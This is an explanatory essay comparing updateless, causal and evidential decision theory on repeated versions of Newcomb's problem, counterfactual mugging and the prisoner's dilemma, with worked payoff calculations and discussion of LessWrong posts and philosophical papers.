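# Updateless decision theory in repeated games, compared with the analysis of the iterated prisoner's dilemma

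## Three decision theories and the games they are tested on

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, specifies an act for every history the agent might observe. Wei Dai proposed UDT in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the arguments about it have since taken place. He did so partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had not yet published the details of his rival proposal.

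Nearly all the problems that motivated UDT are ones an agent faces once. Game theory also has a large literature on repeated games, in which the same players keep meeting. One of its best-known results is that two selfish players who would betray each other in a single prisoner's dilemma may cooperate if they expect to meet again. Updateless agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma too, sometimes without ever meeting again. How the players' choices are connected determines whether UDT gives them the benefits of repetition in a single round, and whether repetition is what makes updateless behaviour sensible in ordinary life.

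### Causal and evidential choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act. Write U for utility, E for expected value, a for an act and o for what the agent has observed so far. Then:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(a), o]

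EDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | a, o]

The *do* comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It marks the act as an intervention from outside, so the agent ignores what the act would reveal about its causes. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that this operator is the only difference between the two formulas.

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree. An agent may take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. For an EDT agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent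 reasons that the money is already in the box or not. If q is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so the CDT agent takes both.

### Choosing before observing

CDT and EDT agents both condition on o, meaning that they work out what is best given everything they now know. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which this costs both of them money. Omega, an honest and almost infallible predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this when Omega tells it that the coin came up tails.

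When Omega asks for the $100, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0 on either theory. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. Nesov also stipulated that the deal is unique and that the agent will never see Omega again, which rules out the prospect of future deals, the most obvious ordinary reason for paying.

CDT and EDT diverge from UDT at different moments. In LessWrong's account, Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and simulating it, and a CDT agent asked before the scan would promise to pay because its promise would affect the simulation. If asked after the scan but before the coin is shown, it would refuse. An EDT agent would still promise at that second point, since it treats its decision as evidence of what the simulation does, and would refuse only after seeing tails. This assumes that the agent gives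 no weight to the possibility that it is itself the simulation. If it does, CDT and EDT agents may pay after all. An agent that would have committed to one act but prefers another when the time comes is dynamically inconsistent, and the usual argument for UDT is that it removes this inconsistency.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a simpler version. A driver who can read intentions finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if the man is going to pay on arrival. In the discussion under the post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) assigned payoffs of 0 for staying in the desert, 10 for reaching town and minus 1 for paying. Once in town, CDT and EDT agents would both compare 9 for paying with 10 for not paying and keep the money, so the driver never picks them up and they get 0. An agent with a policy of paying gets 9.

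### Two versions of UDT

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) reaches the updateless answer by changing what counts as a decision. The agent is an algorithm S that takes its memories and senses as input X and returns an output Y. It chooses Y by considering what follows if S returns Y on input X. Every process that runs S, or a logically equivalent program, on X will then also return Y, and Omega's simulation is one of those processes. An agent who sees tails therefore also determines what Omega, on heads, predicts the agent would have done on tails.

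The original rule, now known as UDT 1.0, is EDT with the observation dropped from the condition. If π(o) is the act with which the agent's procedure answers observation o, then:

UDT 1.0: on observing o, choose the a that maximises E[U | π(o) = a]

The expectation uses the prior, the probabilities the agent held at the start. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a sum. For each way E that the world might run, the agent multiplies the utility of E by M(X, Y, E), the probability that the world would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. It adds up these products and returns the Y with the highest total. Dai called the source of the probabilities M a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left it unspecified, and LessWrong still lists uncertainty about logical facts as something nobody has properly formalised. In the standard puzzles, the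 problem description gives the probabilities, so this gap matters less there than it would in a working agent.

Despite its name, an updateless agent reacts to evidence wherever reacting is part of the best policy, which matters in repeated games. Dai's second example shows this. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The best policy by the prior is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn. Bayesian updating recommends the same policy. However, an updateless agent still cares about branches that the evidence has ruled out, which only makes a difference when its act in the current branch has some bearing on what happens in those branches.

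UDT 1.0 has a bug, which Dai himself found and described in February 2010. It appears in a game where the algorithm runs twice, once with input 1 and once with input 2, and each run returns A or B. Each run earns $10 if the two answers differ and nothing if they match. The agent cares about the total.

In the run with input 1, returning A is worth $20 if the other run returns B, and nothing if the other run also returns A. The problem is symmetrical and gives no reason to favour either guess, so A and B each have an expected value of $10. The other run faces the same tie. If both break it in the same way, say alphabetically, both return A and the agent gets nothing. UDT 1.0 can avoid this if it is given suitable beliefs from the start, for instance that A on input 1 goes with B on input 2, but then the coordination comes from whoever supplied the beliefs.

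Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, picks the whole map from observations to acts in one go:

UDT 1.1: choose the policy π that maximises E[U | π], then on observing o do π(o)

The example has four maps. The two that give the same answer to both inputs are worth $0, and the two that give different answers are worth $20. The last two are tied, but an alphabetical tie-break is now harmless because both runs do the same calculation and choose the same map, and each run gives the answer that the map assigns to its input.

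A variant on LessWrong involves no tie. An agent sees the result of a coin flip and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent thinks it 80% likely that its counterpart on the other side of the coin takes $10. Choosing $10 then has an expected value of $8, and choosing $20 has an expected value of $4, so the agent takes the $10. It does so whenever that probability is above two thirds. A UDT 1.1 agent compares policies and chooses to take $20 on both sides, which guarantees it $20.

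This matters in repeated play. If two players each have two moves and see each other's past moves, a two-round game has five histories at which a player may have to act: the start, and the four possible results of round one. That makes 2⁵ = 32 policies. Three rounds give 21 histories and about 2.1 million policies. The value of cooperating in the first round usually depends on what the policy prescribes in later ones, so valuing each act separately, with a guess about the rest, can go wrong as it did with the coin. Memory helps somewhat, because an agent in round two knows what it did in round one, but it doesn't help with histories that exclude each other. An agent whose partner has just cooperated can't observe what it would do if its partner had just defected, though another player may care a good deal about that. From here on, "UDT" without a number means UDT 1.1.

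### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The standard payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so it is the better choice in both cases if the other player's choice is fixed. Two players who both follow that reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

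If the players are copies, meaning that they run the same decision procedure on the same kind of input, they make the same move, so each gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. EDT and UDT agents who know this cooperate. A CDT agent still defects, because its act does not cause its copy's act and defecting is better whatever the other player does. Standard game theory also favors defection, because mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the single game, meaning that either player could gain by changing its move while the other's stayed the same.

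All of this concerns the one-shot game, which is played only once. In a finitely repeated game, the players play a number of rounds that both know in advance. Because they know which round is last, they can use backward induction, which settles the last move first and works back to the start. In an indefinitely repeated game, another round follows each one with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability, so no round is known to be the last. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ = 0.9. Each player's expected total payoff is then 30 if both always cooperate and 10 if both always defect.

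Both kinds of game can therefore have the same average length, say ten rounds, even though the reasoning differs. In the indefinite game, a player has something to lose by defecting in any round, provided that the other player reacts.

### How one choice can be linked to another

Repetition matters because of that proviso. If the other player uses tit for tat, it cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move, so defecting in one round brings a defection in the next. This link is causal and runs through the record of past moves, so a CDT agent takes full account of it. A player of this sort is record-based, meaning that it responds only to what the agent has done.

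Copies' choices are linked differently. Neither copy reacts to the other, and they may never learn what the other did, but their choices are correlated because the same procedure produces both. An EDT agent counts any such correlation that its probabilities contain. UDT is more selective, at least on AlephNeil's reading. His test case is the smoking lesion, which disposes people to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of having the lesion, so a simple EDT agent abstains. AlephNeil argues that a UDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not depend on what the agent's procedure returns, and the agent should choose as though the supposed correlation with its decision were absent. One reader who otherwise liked his post complained that reframing the problem to get the right answer "seems like cheating". The complaint has some force for that puzzle,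 but the correlation between copies does depend on the procedure's output, so their case needs no reframing.

The hitchhiker's driver predicts the agent's policy and acts on that prediction before the agent has done anything, so he is neither a copy of the agent nor a player who reacts to past moves. A policy-reading player, or predictor, can also respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise, as Omega does when the coin lands heads. Prediction is easy to confuse with correlation because the two can produce the same payoffs in a single round. Against an opponent who reads the agent's policy perfectly and matches it, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, just as against a copy. Over many rounds the payoffs can differ, because a copy does whatever the agent's own procedure does, while a policy-reader follows its own rule. It might, for example, cooperate only with agents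 who would punish a defection that has never happened.

UDT was designed for problems involving correlation and prediction. Wei Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) gives ten items, including Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a sleeper who cannot tell how many times she has woken. None is about two players who meet repeatedly and remember their earlier meetings. In repeated games, players can also react to each other's past moves, but CDT could already handle that. So a UDT agent's cooperation in a repeated game does not by itself show that updatelessness played a role, since a CDT agent facing the same opponent might also have cooperated.

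### A theory for one player

AlephNeil's post makes this more precise. He draws decision problems as trees with two basic kinds of branching point, those where the Player chooses and those where Nature does, with probabilities fixed at the outset. He then asks when the usual method of updating on what one sees and maximizing from there fails. Having several moves in a row is not enough to make it fail. If the Player forgets nothing and the game is sure to end, she can work backwards from the end, and updating at each point gives the right answer. If her utility is also just the sum of what she earns at each move, and her moves do not alter the later problems, she can solve each problem separately.

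The breakdown occurs when the Player forgets, or when the game has a third kind of branching point, where what happens depends on her strategy for some situation, whether or not she has carried it out yet. AlephNeil calls the things that act at such points "telepathic robots". Omega and the driver in the desert are both examples.

A record-based opponent's replies depend on past moves, which are already in the tree, so the Player can treat the opponent as part of Nature. Against such an opponent, an updateless agent and an agent that updates should expect the same total payoff, provided they start from the same prior. They may still differ at histories that their best policy never reaches, because what a policy prescribes there doesn't affect its prior value. AlephNeil states the result for games that must end, but much the same reasoning applies to indefinite repetition with δ below 1, because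 rounds far enough ahead carry almost no weight.

In the same post, AlephNeil says that UDT solves decision problems for a single Player, and that anyone else in the game has to enter as a robot of the non-telepathic type. The agent tries to predict this robot's behaviour from its source code, without asking what would be rational for it given its goals. Game theorists usually do ask this about other players, and an equilibrium answers it for all the players at once. UDT as AlephNeil describes it gives one player's best policy against opponents whose rules, or whose probabilities of following various rules, are already in the prior.

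This restriction is real but limited. It makes no difference when the opponent's rule is known. Against a copy, the single-player reading is almost literally true, because one procedure chooses for both sides. The restriction causes difficulty when two updateless players have different aims, because each would have to appear in the other's prior as a mechanism while choosing its own policy in light of that.

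## Newcomb's problem played many times

Newcomb's problem is easy to extend to repeated play because only one of the two parties, the agent, has a goal. Suppose the agent plays ten rounds, each with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000 at stake, and wants to maximize its total winnings. It knows the number of rounds and, more importantly, how the predictor works.

### A predictor that foresees every choice

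Take a policy-reading predictor that studies the agent before round one, works out what it will do in all ten rounds, and fills the closed boxes accordingly. Suppose it makes no mistakes. An agent that takes both boxes in j of the rounds then gets

$1,000,000 × (10 − j) + $1,000 × j

Taking one box throughout yields $10,000,000. Taking both only in the last round yields $9,001,000, and taking both throughout yields $10,000.

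A UDT agent compares these totals and never takes both boxes. It takes one box even in the last round, because if it planned to take both there, the predictor would leave the closed box empty and the agent would end up $999,000 worse off. An EDT agent makes the same choices, deciding one round at a time, because in every round taking one box is evidence that the closed box is full. The ranking of the plans is the same if the predictor is right 99% of the time in each round. The expected totals are then $9,900,000 for always taking one box, $8,921,000 for taking both only in the last round, and $110,000 for always taking both.

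A CDT agent faces ten sealed boxes, one per round. If k of them are full, taking only the sealed box in every round pays k million dollars, and taking both boxes in every round pays $10,000 more, whatever k is. So the agent takes both every time, and because the predictor foresaw this, k is zero. Repetition gives it no reason to change, since none of its choices affects what is in any box. Nine empty boxes in a row give it no reason either, because it already knew the rules and expected the boxes to be empty, unlike an agent that has to learn the rules by trial.

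Over ten rounds, the gap in winnings between one-boxers and followers of CDT grows from $999,000 to $9,990,000. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses the "why ain'cha rich" argument, which counts the greater wealth of one-boxers as a reason to favour their theory. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, so the money doesn't show who chose well. Meacham grants that this reply is consistent but doesn't find it very satisfying. If the reply works for one round, the larger gap over ten rounds doesn't undermine it.

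The CDT agent would welcome a chance to commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor studies it. Schwarz writes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that nobody disputes that an agent able to do this should do it. He means a commitment that turns the later self into an automaton. Willpower is not enough because, as Meacham points out, an agent that always follows its decision theory can't carry out a plan that violates the theory, however firmly it resolves to. A CDT agent that only promised itself to take one box ten times would therefore break the promise once the boxes were sealed, and the predictor would foresee this.

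EDT and UDT agree here only because the closed box hides its contents. In a version where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. Schwarz notes that EDT recommends taking both boxes in this version, since the choice is no longer evidence about anything the agent can't see. With ten rounds, an EDT agent takes both boxes in the tenth. Because it knows that it will, it has no reason to leave the $1,000 in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. It ends up with $10,000, like the CDT agent. The UDT agent leaves the visible $1,000 in every round and gets $10,000,000. Many of the one-boxers in a class Schwarz taught accepted that their reasoning also applied to the transparent boxes, which suggests that they were closer to UDT than to EDT.

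Schwarz doubts, though, that it pays in general to be a one-boxer. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the closed box only for agents who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but ordinary one-boxers get $1,000 and ordinary two-boxers get $1,001,000. If an updateless agent is going to face one of the two problems, one-boxing in the ordinary problem is the better policy when its prior probability of facing that problem exceeds about 0.50025. An agent that starts out knowing it faces ten ordinary rounds can ignore the Revenge, but one whose prior predates that knowledge has to take it into account. Schwarz sees no grounds for thinking either problem more likely than the other.

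### A predictor that copies the last choice

Now replace the policy-reader with a record-based predictor that follows a simple rule. It fills the closed box in round one. After that, it fills the box if the agent took only one box in the previous round and leaves it empty otherwise. The totals change as follows:

| Policy | Policy-reading predictor | Record-based predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One box in every round | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
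| One box nine times, then both | $9,001,000 | $10,001,000 |
| Both boxes in every round | $10,000 | $1,010,000 |

The best policy against the record-based predictor is to take one box in each of the first nine rounds and both boxes in the tenth, and all three theories recommend it. In any of the first nine rounds, taking both boxes gains $1,000 but causes the next closed box to be empty, which costs $1,000,000. In the tenth round there is no next box, so taking both gains $1,000 without a later loss. CDT counts the loss in earlier rounds because the agent's choice causes it. An EDT agent remembers its previous choice, so its present choice is evidence only about the next closed box, not the current one. A UDT agent picks the policy with the highest total payoff.

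Backward induction leads the agent to take both boxes in round ten, the last round, and one box in every round before it. Its plan to take both in round ten gives it no reason to do the same in round nine, because whether the tenth box is full depends on what the agent did in round nine and not on what it is about to do in round ten. The predictor is a mechanism with no stake in the outcome, and it does not reason about the last round. A reasoning opponent who expected a defection in round ten might see no point in rewarding cooperation in round nine, which is how cooperation unravels between two such players.

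An agent could not tell from the predictor's success rate which kind of predictor it faced. The record-based predictor is right in nine rounds out of ten against the best policy, and also against an agent that always takes both boxes, where it errs only in round one. An agent that alternated between one box and both could identify the record-based predictor, which would be wrong in every round after the first. An EDT agent that knew only the 90% figure would value taking one box in round ten at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000, so it would take one box and pass up a free $1,000.

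### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

If filling the box counts as cooperating, the record-based predictor is playing tit for tat. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives a reason to take the resemblance seriously. He imagines two separated prisoners who are each offered $1,000, to take or leave. Each also gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves the thousand. If both leave it, they get $1,000,000 each, if both take it, they get $1,000 each, and if only one takes it, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking the thousand is defecting.

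Lewis describes the prisoner's dilemma from one prisoner's side in three statements: (1) I am offered a thousand; (2) nothing I do now affects whether I get my million; and (3) I get my million if and only if you do not take your thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the first two statements are the same, but I get my million "if and only if it is predicted that I do not take ...".

He argues by weakening that replacement until the prisoner's version is a special case of it. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction either, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could justify one. Simulation is such a process, and one way to simulate a player is to put a replica of that player in the same situation and see what it does. Another person in the same situation is a kind of replica, though probably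 a poor one, so the other prisoner's choice can take the place of the prediction.

EDT and CDT can disagree even when the replica predicts only slightly better than chance. Let A be the agent's probability that the replica predicts correctly if he takes the thousand, and B the same probability if he leaves it. The evidential value of leaving it is B × $1,000,000, and that of taking it is (1 − A) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it is better when A + B exceeds 1.001, which means that the average of the two probabilities must exceed 0.5005. In general, the average must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the small prize were half as big as the large one, the threshold would be 75%. Below the threshold, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the thousand.

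The equivalence does not settle that argument. Lewis favors taking both boxes and defecting, however alike the prisoners are. He concludes that one-boxing because the predictor is reliable and cooperating because the prisoners think alike are the same position, and that the opposing views are also the same as each other.

In repeated play, CDT's recommendation depends on the second statement, that nothing I do now affects whether I get my million. If ten boxes are sealed in advance, my choices can't affect any of the millions. With the record-based predictor, my choice can't affect the current round's million, but it can affect the next one, and that is enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

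The equivalence is also less complete than Lewis's title suggests. He finds two Newcomb problems in one prisoner's dilemma, one for each prisoner, but a Newcomb predictor need not have any preferences. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some versions qualify: those in which chooser and predictor both prefer correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing, which is the equilibrium. A predictor that cares only about being right is indifferent between the two. A predictor that pays the $1,000,000 itself, but values the agent's one-boxing at $2,000,000, does have this preference. It would gain $1,000,000 by filling the box for a one-boxer but $2,000,000 by leaving it empty, so it is tempted to defect as well.

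### Whether repetition explains the disagreement

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2005) uses Lewis's equivalence to apply game theory's results on the repeated prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem. He concludes that two-boxing is right if the problem occurs once, and one-boxing is right if it is repeated indefinitely. He argues that both answers can seem plausible because Robert Nozick's 1969 paper, which introduced philosophers to the problem, left unclear which version was meant.

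An indefinite horizon leads a CDT agent to take one box when the predictor is record-based. If another round follows with probability δ, taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses δ × $1,000,000 in expectation, so the agent takes one box in every round as long as δ exceeds 0.001. But the indefinite horizon adds very little, because with ten known rounds the same agent already takes one box in nine of them. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, game theorists need an uncertain ending to stop two reasoning players from working backward from a known last round and defecting in every round. The record-based predictor doesn't reason backward, because it only copies the agent's last choice.

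If the predictor reads the agent's policy and seals all the boxes before the first round, δ doesn't affect what the agents choose. The CDT agent takes both boxes in every round and the EDT and UDT agents take one, as they would in a single round. People who disagree about the single problem will also disagree about this repeated version, so their disagreement can't come only from some of them imagining one round and others many.

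An intermediate case is more favourable to Schmidt-Petri's claim. Suppose the policy-reader studies the agent afresh before each round and then fills that round's box, and the agent expects to keep taking one box unless it ever takes both, after which it would always take both. Taking both now would then change what the agent does later, and the predictor would foresee the change. With δ = 0.9 there are nine further rounds in expectation, so the agent would gain $1,000 and lose 9 × $999,000 = $8,991,000. A CDT agent with this expectation takes one box. The indefinite horizon is needed here, because the agent would take both boxes in a known last round regardless, and the expectation would then fail for every earlier round by backward induction. However, CDT does not require the agent to have this expectation. If the agent expects to take both boxes from now on whatever it does, then taking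 both is best. When one-boxing is better, it is because of its effect on later boxes, and two-boxers never denied that this could be a good reason to take one box.

Schmidt-Petri also argues that the predictor's accuracy needs no supernatural explanation, because two players who maximise their payoffs in a symmetric game will behave alike. That would explain why a predictor is right about people who all reason in the same way. But in the single game it would always predict two-boxing and be wrong about every one-boxer, whereas Newcomb's predictor is supposed to be right about both.

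Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, offers a different explanation of one-boxing's appeal, which does not depend on repeated play. She suggests that people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because they think the players can jointly cause an agreed outcome, not because they treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's. One-boxers may naturally, but without justification, assume that they and the predictor have the same joint power. This explanation fits cases where the predictor has something to gain better than cases where the predictor is a machine.

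### Spohn's way out for a causal theorist

In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn accepts two-boxing when the problem is played once but shares the intuition that it can't be rational to stay poor when one could get rich. His proposal is mainly about the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and he extends it to repeated Newcomb with little change.

In a 1985 *Synthese* paper on the iterated versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, Roy Sorensen used the name "mirror principle" for the claim that two rational agents with the same evidence and preferences will make the same choice, unless they choose at random. Lawrence Davis had argued in 1977 that such players should therefore cooperate. Spohn accepts the principle but thinks it is incomplete, because it doesn't say how the agents get from their evidence and preferences to a choice. If they use standard game theory, they will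 make the same choice by both defecting. The same gap weakens Schmidt-Petri's appeal to symmetry.

Spohn's own idea starts with how the agent's view changes over time. Suppose again that the predictor fills each box just before its round, with 99% accuracy. In round one, the agent can regard its choice in round five as correlated with a prediction the predictor hasn't made yet. On that view, taking one box in round five is worth $979,000 more than taking both. When round five arrives, the choice can no longer affect the prediction, and taking both looks $1,000 better. Spohn calls this a trap and compares it to eating out of frustration, where satisfying the desire to eat doesn't remove the frustration that caused it.

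Spohn argues that an agent that recognises the trap should change its utilities. In round five it should value taking one box more, or taking both less, by enough to restore the $979,000 advantage that one-boxing had from the earlier viewpoint. He compares the effect to that of an authority that punishes defectors, except that it comes from the agent's own insight. The change applies in the last round too, so backward induction cannot start. Round one is more awkward because the agent has no earlier viewpoint to return to. If it took both boxes in round one and one box afterwards, it would end up with $9,001,000 against a perfect predictor. Spohn adds that in the prisoner's dilemma, present actions may strengthen the correlation one expects later, which could justify cooperating from the start.

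He concedes that the solution "may seem cheap or miraculous" and that he has not worked it out formally. A critic could add that an agent whose utilities have changed is no longer solving the original problem, which was just to get the most money. A UDT agent one-boxes while still wanting money throughout, because even in round ten it ranks policies by the probabilities it held at the start. This is also strange by ordinary causal standards, since the agent knowingly leaves $1,000 in the open box, but the reasoning applies to round one as well.

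Spohn later stopped relying on repetition. In *Dependency Equilibria*, he has the agent include its own present and future decision situations in its causal picture of the world, and argues that this can make taking one box rational "without assuming causal mystery". Schwarz reports that by 2011 Spohn was recommending that people bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, even if they do not know whether they will ever meet a predictor.

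## Counterfactual mugging played many times

Counterfactual mugging is a harder test of UDT than Newcomb's problem because the agent already knows it has lost the coin toss when Omega asks for the money. Omega asks for $100 on tails and, on heads, pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on tails. Without Nesov's stipulation that the deal is unique, the result depends on whether Omega tosses a new coin each time and on what it checks before paying. The cases below assume that the agent is not a simulation run by Omega.

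### A fresh coin each round

Suppose there are ten rounds, each with its own fair coin. Before the first round, a policy-reading Omega works out what the agent would do on tails in every round. An agent that pays whenever asked expects to gain $4,950 a round, or $49,500 in all, while one that never pays gains nothing. The paying agent loses money only if all ten coins land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, because a single heads brings in $10,000 and nine tails cost only $900.

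A UDT agent pays every time the coin lands tails. A CDT agent refuses every time, because Omega has already made all its predictions and paying the $100 would gain the agent nothing in this round or any later one. The CDT agent can expect to see about five heads and collect nothing from any of them.

Whether an EDT agent pays depends on the horizon. With ten known rounds, an EDT agent that sees tails refuses every time, by the same backward induction that led it to take both transparent boxes. But suppose the series continues with probability 0.9 after each round, and the agent takes paying now as a sign that it will pay whenever Omega asks. It then expects nine further rounds, and paying is evidence that it will gain an average of $4,950 in each, or 9 × $4,950 = $44,550 in total, so it pays. An agent can therefore update on tails and still pay, provided it sees some connection between this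 payment and later rounds.

The CDT agent refuses to pay in every tails round, even though it would have planned to pay if it had chosen before Omega studied it. Each refusal violates what Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, calls dynamic consistency.

If Omega instead studies the agent again before each toss, a CDT agent that has just seen tails in round one would bind itself to pay in the remaining nine rounds, which has an expected value of $44,550. It would still keep its $100 in round one, because its interest in future tosses gives it no reason to pay for one it has already lost.

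### A predictor that checks the last payment

Now suppose Omega keeps a record of the agent's past choices instead of reading its policy. On heads, Omega pays $10,000 if the agent paid the last time it was asked, and it treats an agent it has never asked as having paid. Omega still flips a new coin each round.

Paying now keeps the agent's record free of refusals until the next tails. In a long series, an average of one heads comes up before the next tails, so paying $100 brings an expected $10,000. If another round follows with probability δ, the expected number of heads before the next tails is δ/(2 − δ). At δ = 0.9 the payment is worth about $8,180, and paying is better whenever δ exceeds about 0.02.

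All three theories therefore recommend paying. With ten known rounds, they also agree on refusing in the tenth, when a clean record is no longer useful. In round nine, paying still gives an even chance of $10,000. The problem has become an ordinary investment. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* wrote that the decision to pay is "a lot less unintuitive" in an iterated game, which is true of this one.

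### One toss for the whole series

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a series in which Omega tosses a coin once and then comes back every week. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 each week, forever. If it landed heads, Omega simulates what the agent would have done on tails and pays the agent $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent pays.

Cut to ten rounds, this series has the same expected totals as the one with fresh coins and a policy-reading Omega:

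| Policy | Fresh coins, policy-reading | Fresh coins, record-based | One toss, policy-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever asked | $49,500 | $49,500 | $49,500 |
| Pay, except in round ten | $44,550 | $49,550 | $44,550 |
| Never pay | $0 | about $9,990 | $0 |

The risks are very different, though. With one toss, the payer either loses $1,000 or gains $100,000, so its chance of ending up behind is one half, compared with 1 in 1,024 with fresh coins. Over fifty years of weekly visits, one toss would still give the payer an equal chance of losing $260,000 or gaining $26 million, whereas with fresh coins the chance of an overall loss would shrink towards zero.

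A UDT agent still pays every week. Under its prior, a plan to pay in k of the weeks has an expected value of k × $4,950, so each extra week of paying adds $4,950. As in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent's output also determines what Omega predicts in the heads world, and this holds in every week.

CDT and EDT agents refuse from the first week, because the toss has already settled everything that could have made paying worthwhile. An indefinite horizon no longer changes EDT's answer. If paying today is a sign of paying later, it is a sign of more losses and no rewards. Neither agent has any reason to bind itself for the weeks ahead, whereas the CDT agent did bind itself when the coins were fresh.

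One commenter on Demski's post thought the series was much like a single visit at which Omega asks for a recurring payment, which seems right. Ten weekly payments of $100 against ten rewards of $10,000 add up to one payment of $1,000 against one reward of $100,000. UDT gives the same verdict in both cases because it averages over the two ways the coin could have landed, however many rounds there are.

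This assumes that each dollar matters as much as the last. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* drops that assumption in a toy example where the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. Demski treats the heads and tails branches as two parties to a bargain and picks the number of payments that maximizes the product of their final wealth. Two payments give $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, a product of 6.15 million. Three give $30,500 and $200, a product of 6.10 million, so the agent stops after two.

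He offers this as a hint that a bargaining version of UDT might not keep paying forever. But maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms, so an ordinary UDT agent with an even prior would also stop at two if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. It would stop because it was running short of money, not because of how long ago the coin was tossed.

### Whether the intuition comes from repeated dealings

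People who feel that they ought to pay in Nesov's original problem may be relying on habits formed in repeated dealings. In ordinary life, someone who honours a losing bet keeps a good reputation and is offered more bets. People who are told that a deal is unique may say they accept this but still react intuitively as if it would be repeated.

An example from the discussion under Nesov's post supports this suspicion. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left, one of them the winner. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. One reader said that you owe it to him, and another pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. A third objected that your long-term relationship with Bob makes the $100 an investment. Someone else doubted that the two outcomes were linked, since Bob might have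 given you a winning ticket even if you would not have repaid him for a losing one.

If the intuition does come from repeated dealings, a natural defence is that an agent that pays in a long run of such deals gets richer, so paying is a good rule, and the single case is just one application of it. This defence works well when a new coin is tossed each round. If the series is long enough, the agent will receive close to $4,950 per round on average, and the defence doesn't require anyone to care about a world that didn't happen.

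The single-toss series removes that support. However long it runs, an agent who pays after tails never receives anything and loses exactly $100 a round. The $4,950 is only an average over the two possible results of the toss. So someone who would pay in a one-off mugging because paying comes out ahead in the long run should refuse here, and would need a different reason to pay.

Demski expects many readers to be willing to pay at first but to feel foolish by the hundredth week. This is roughly what the repeated-dealings explanation predicts, since the habit of paying should weaken when repeated payments bring nothing back. But several commenters said they would go on paying, and one of them noted that it would be reasonable to distrust someone who hadn't mentioned the later payments in advance. Demski later conceded that the scenario mainly persuades people who already share his unease. A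 few comments on a specialist forum are weak evidence about people's intuitions, but they suggest that some people's willingness to pay doesn't depend on getting something back over time.

### Agents shaped by many similar problems

A defender of the long-run average can also consider problems outside the one series. Yudkowsky did so in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a post about problems his own theory could not solve, published a few weeks before Dai proposed UDT. In his version, Omega asks for $1,000 and the missed prize is $1 million. He argued that an agent expecting many such problems would modify itself into one that pays.

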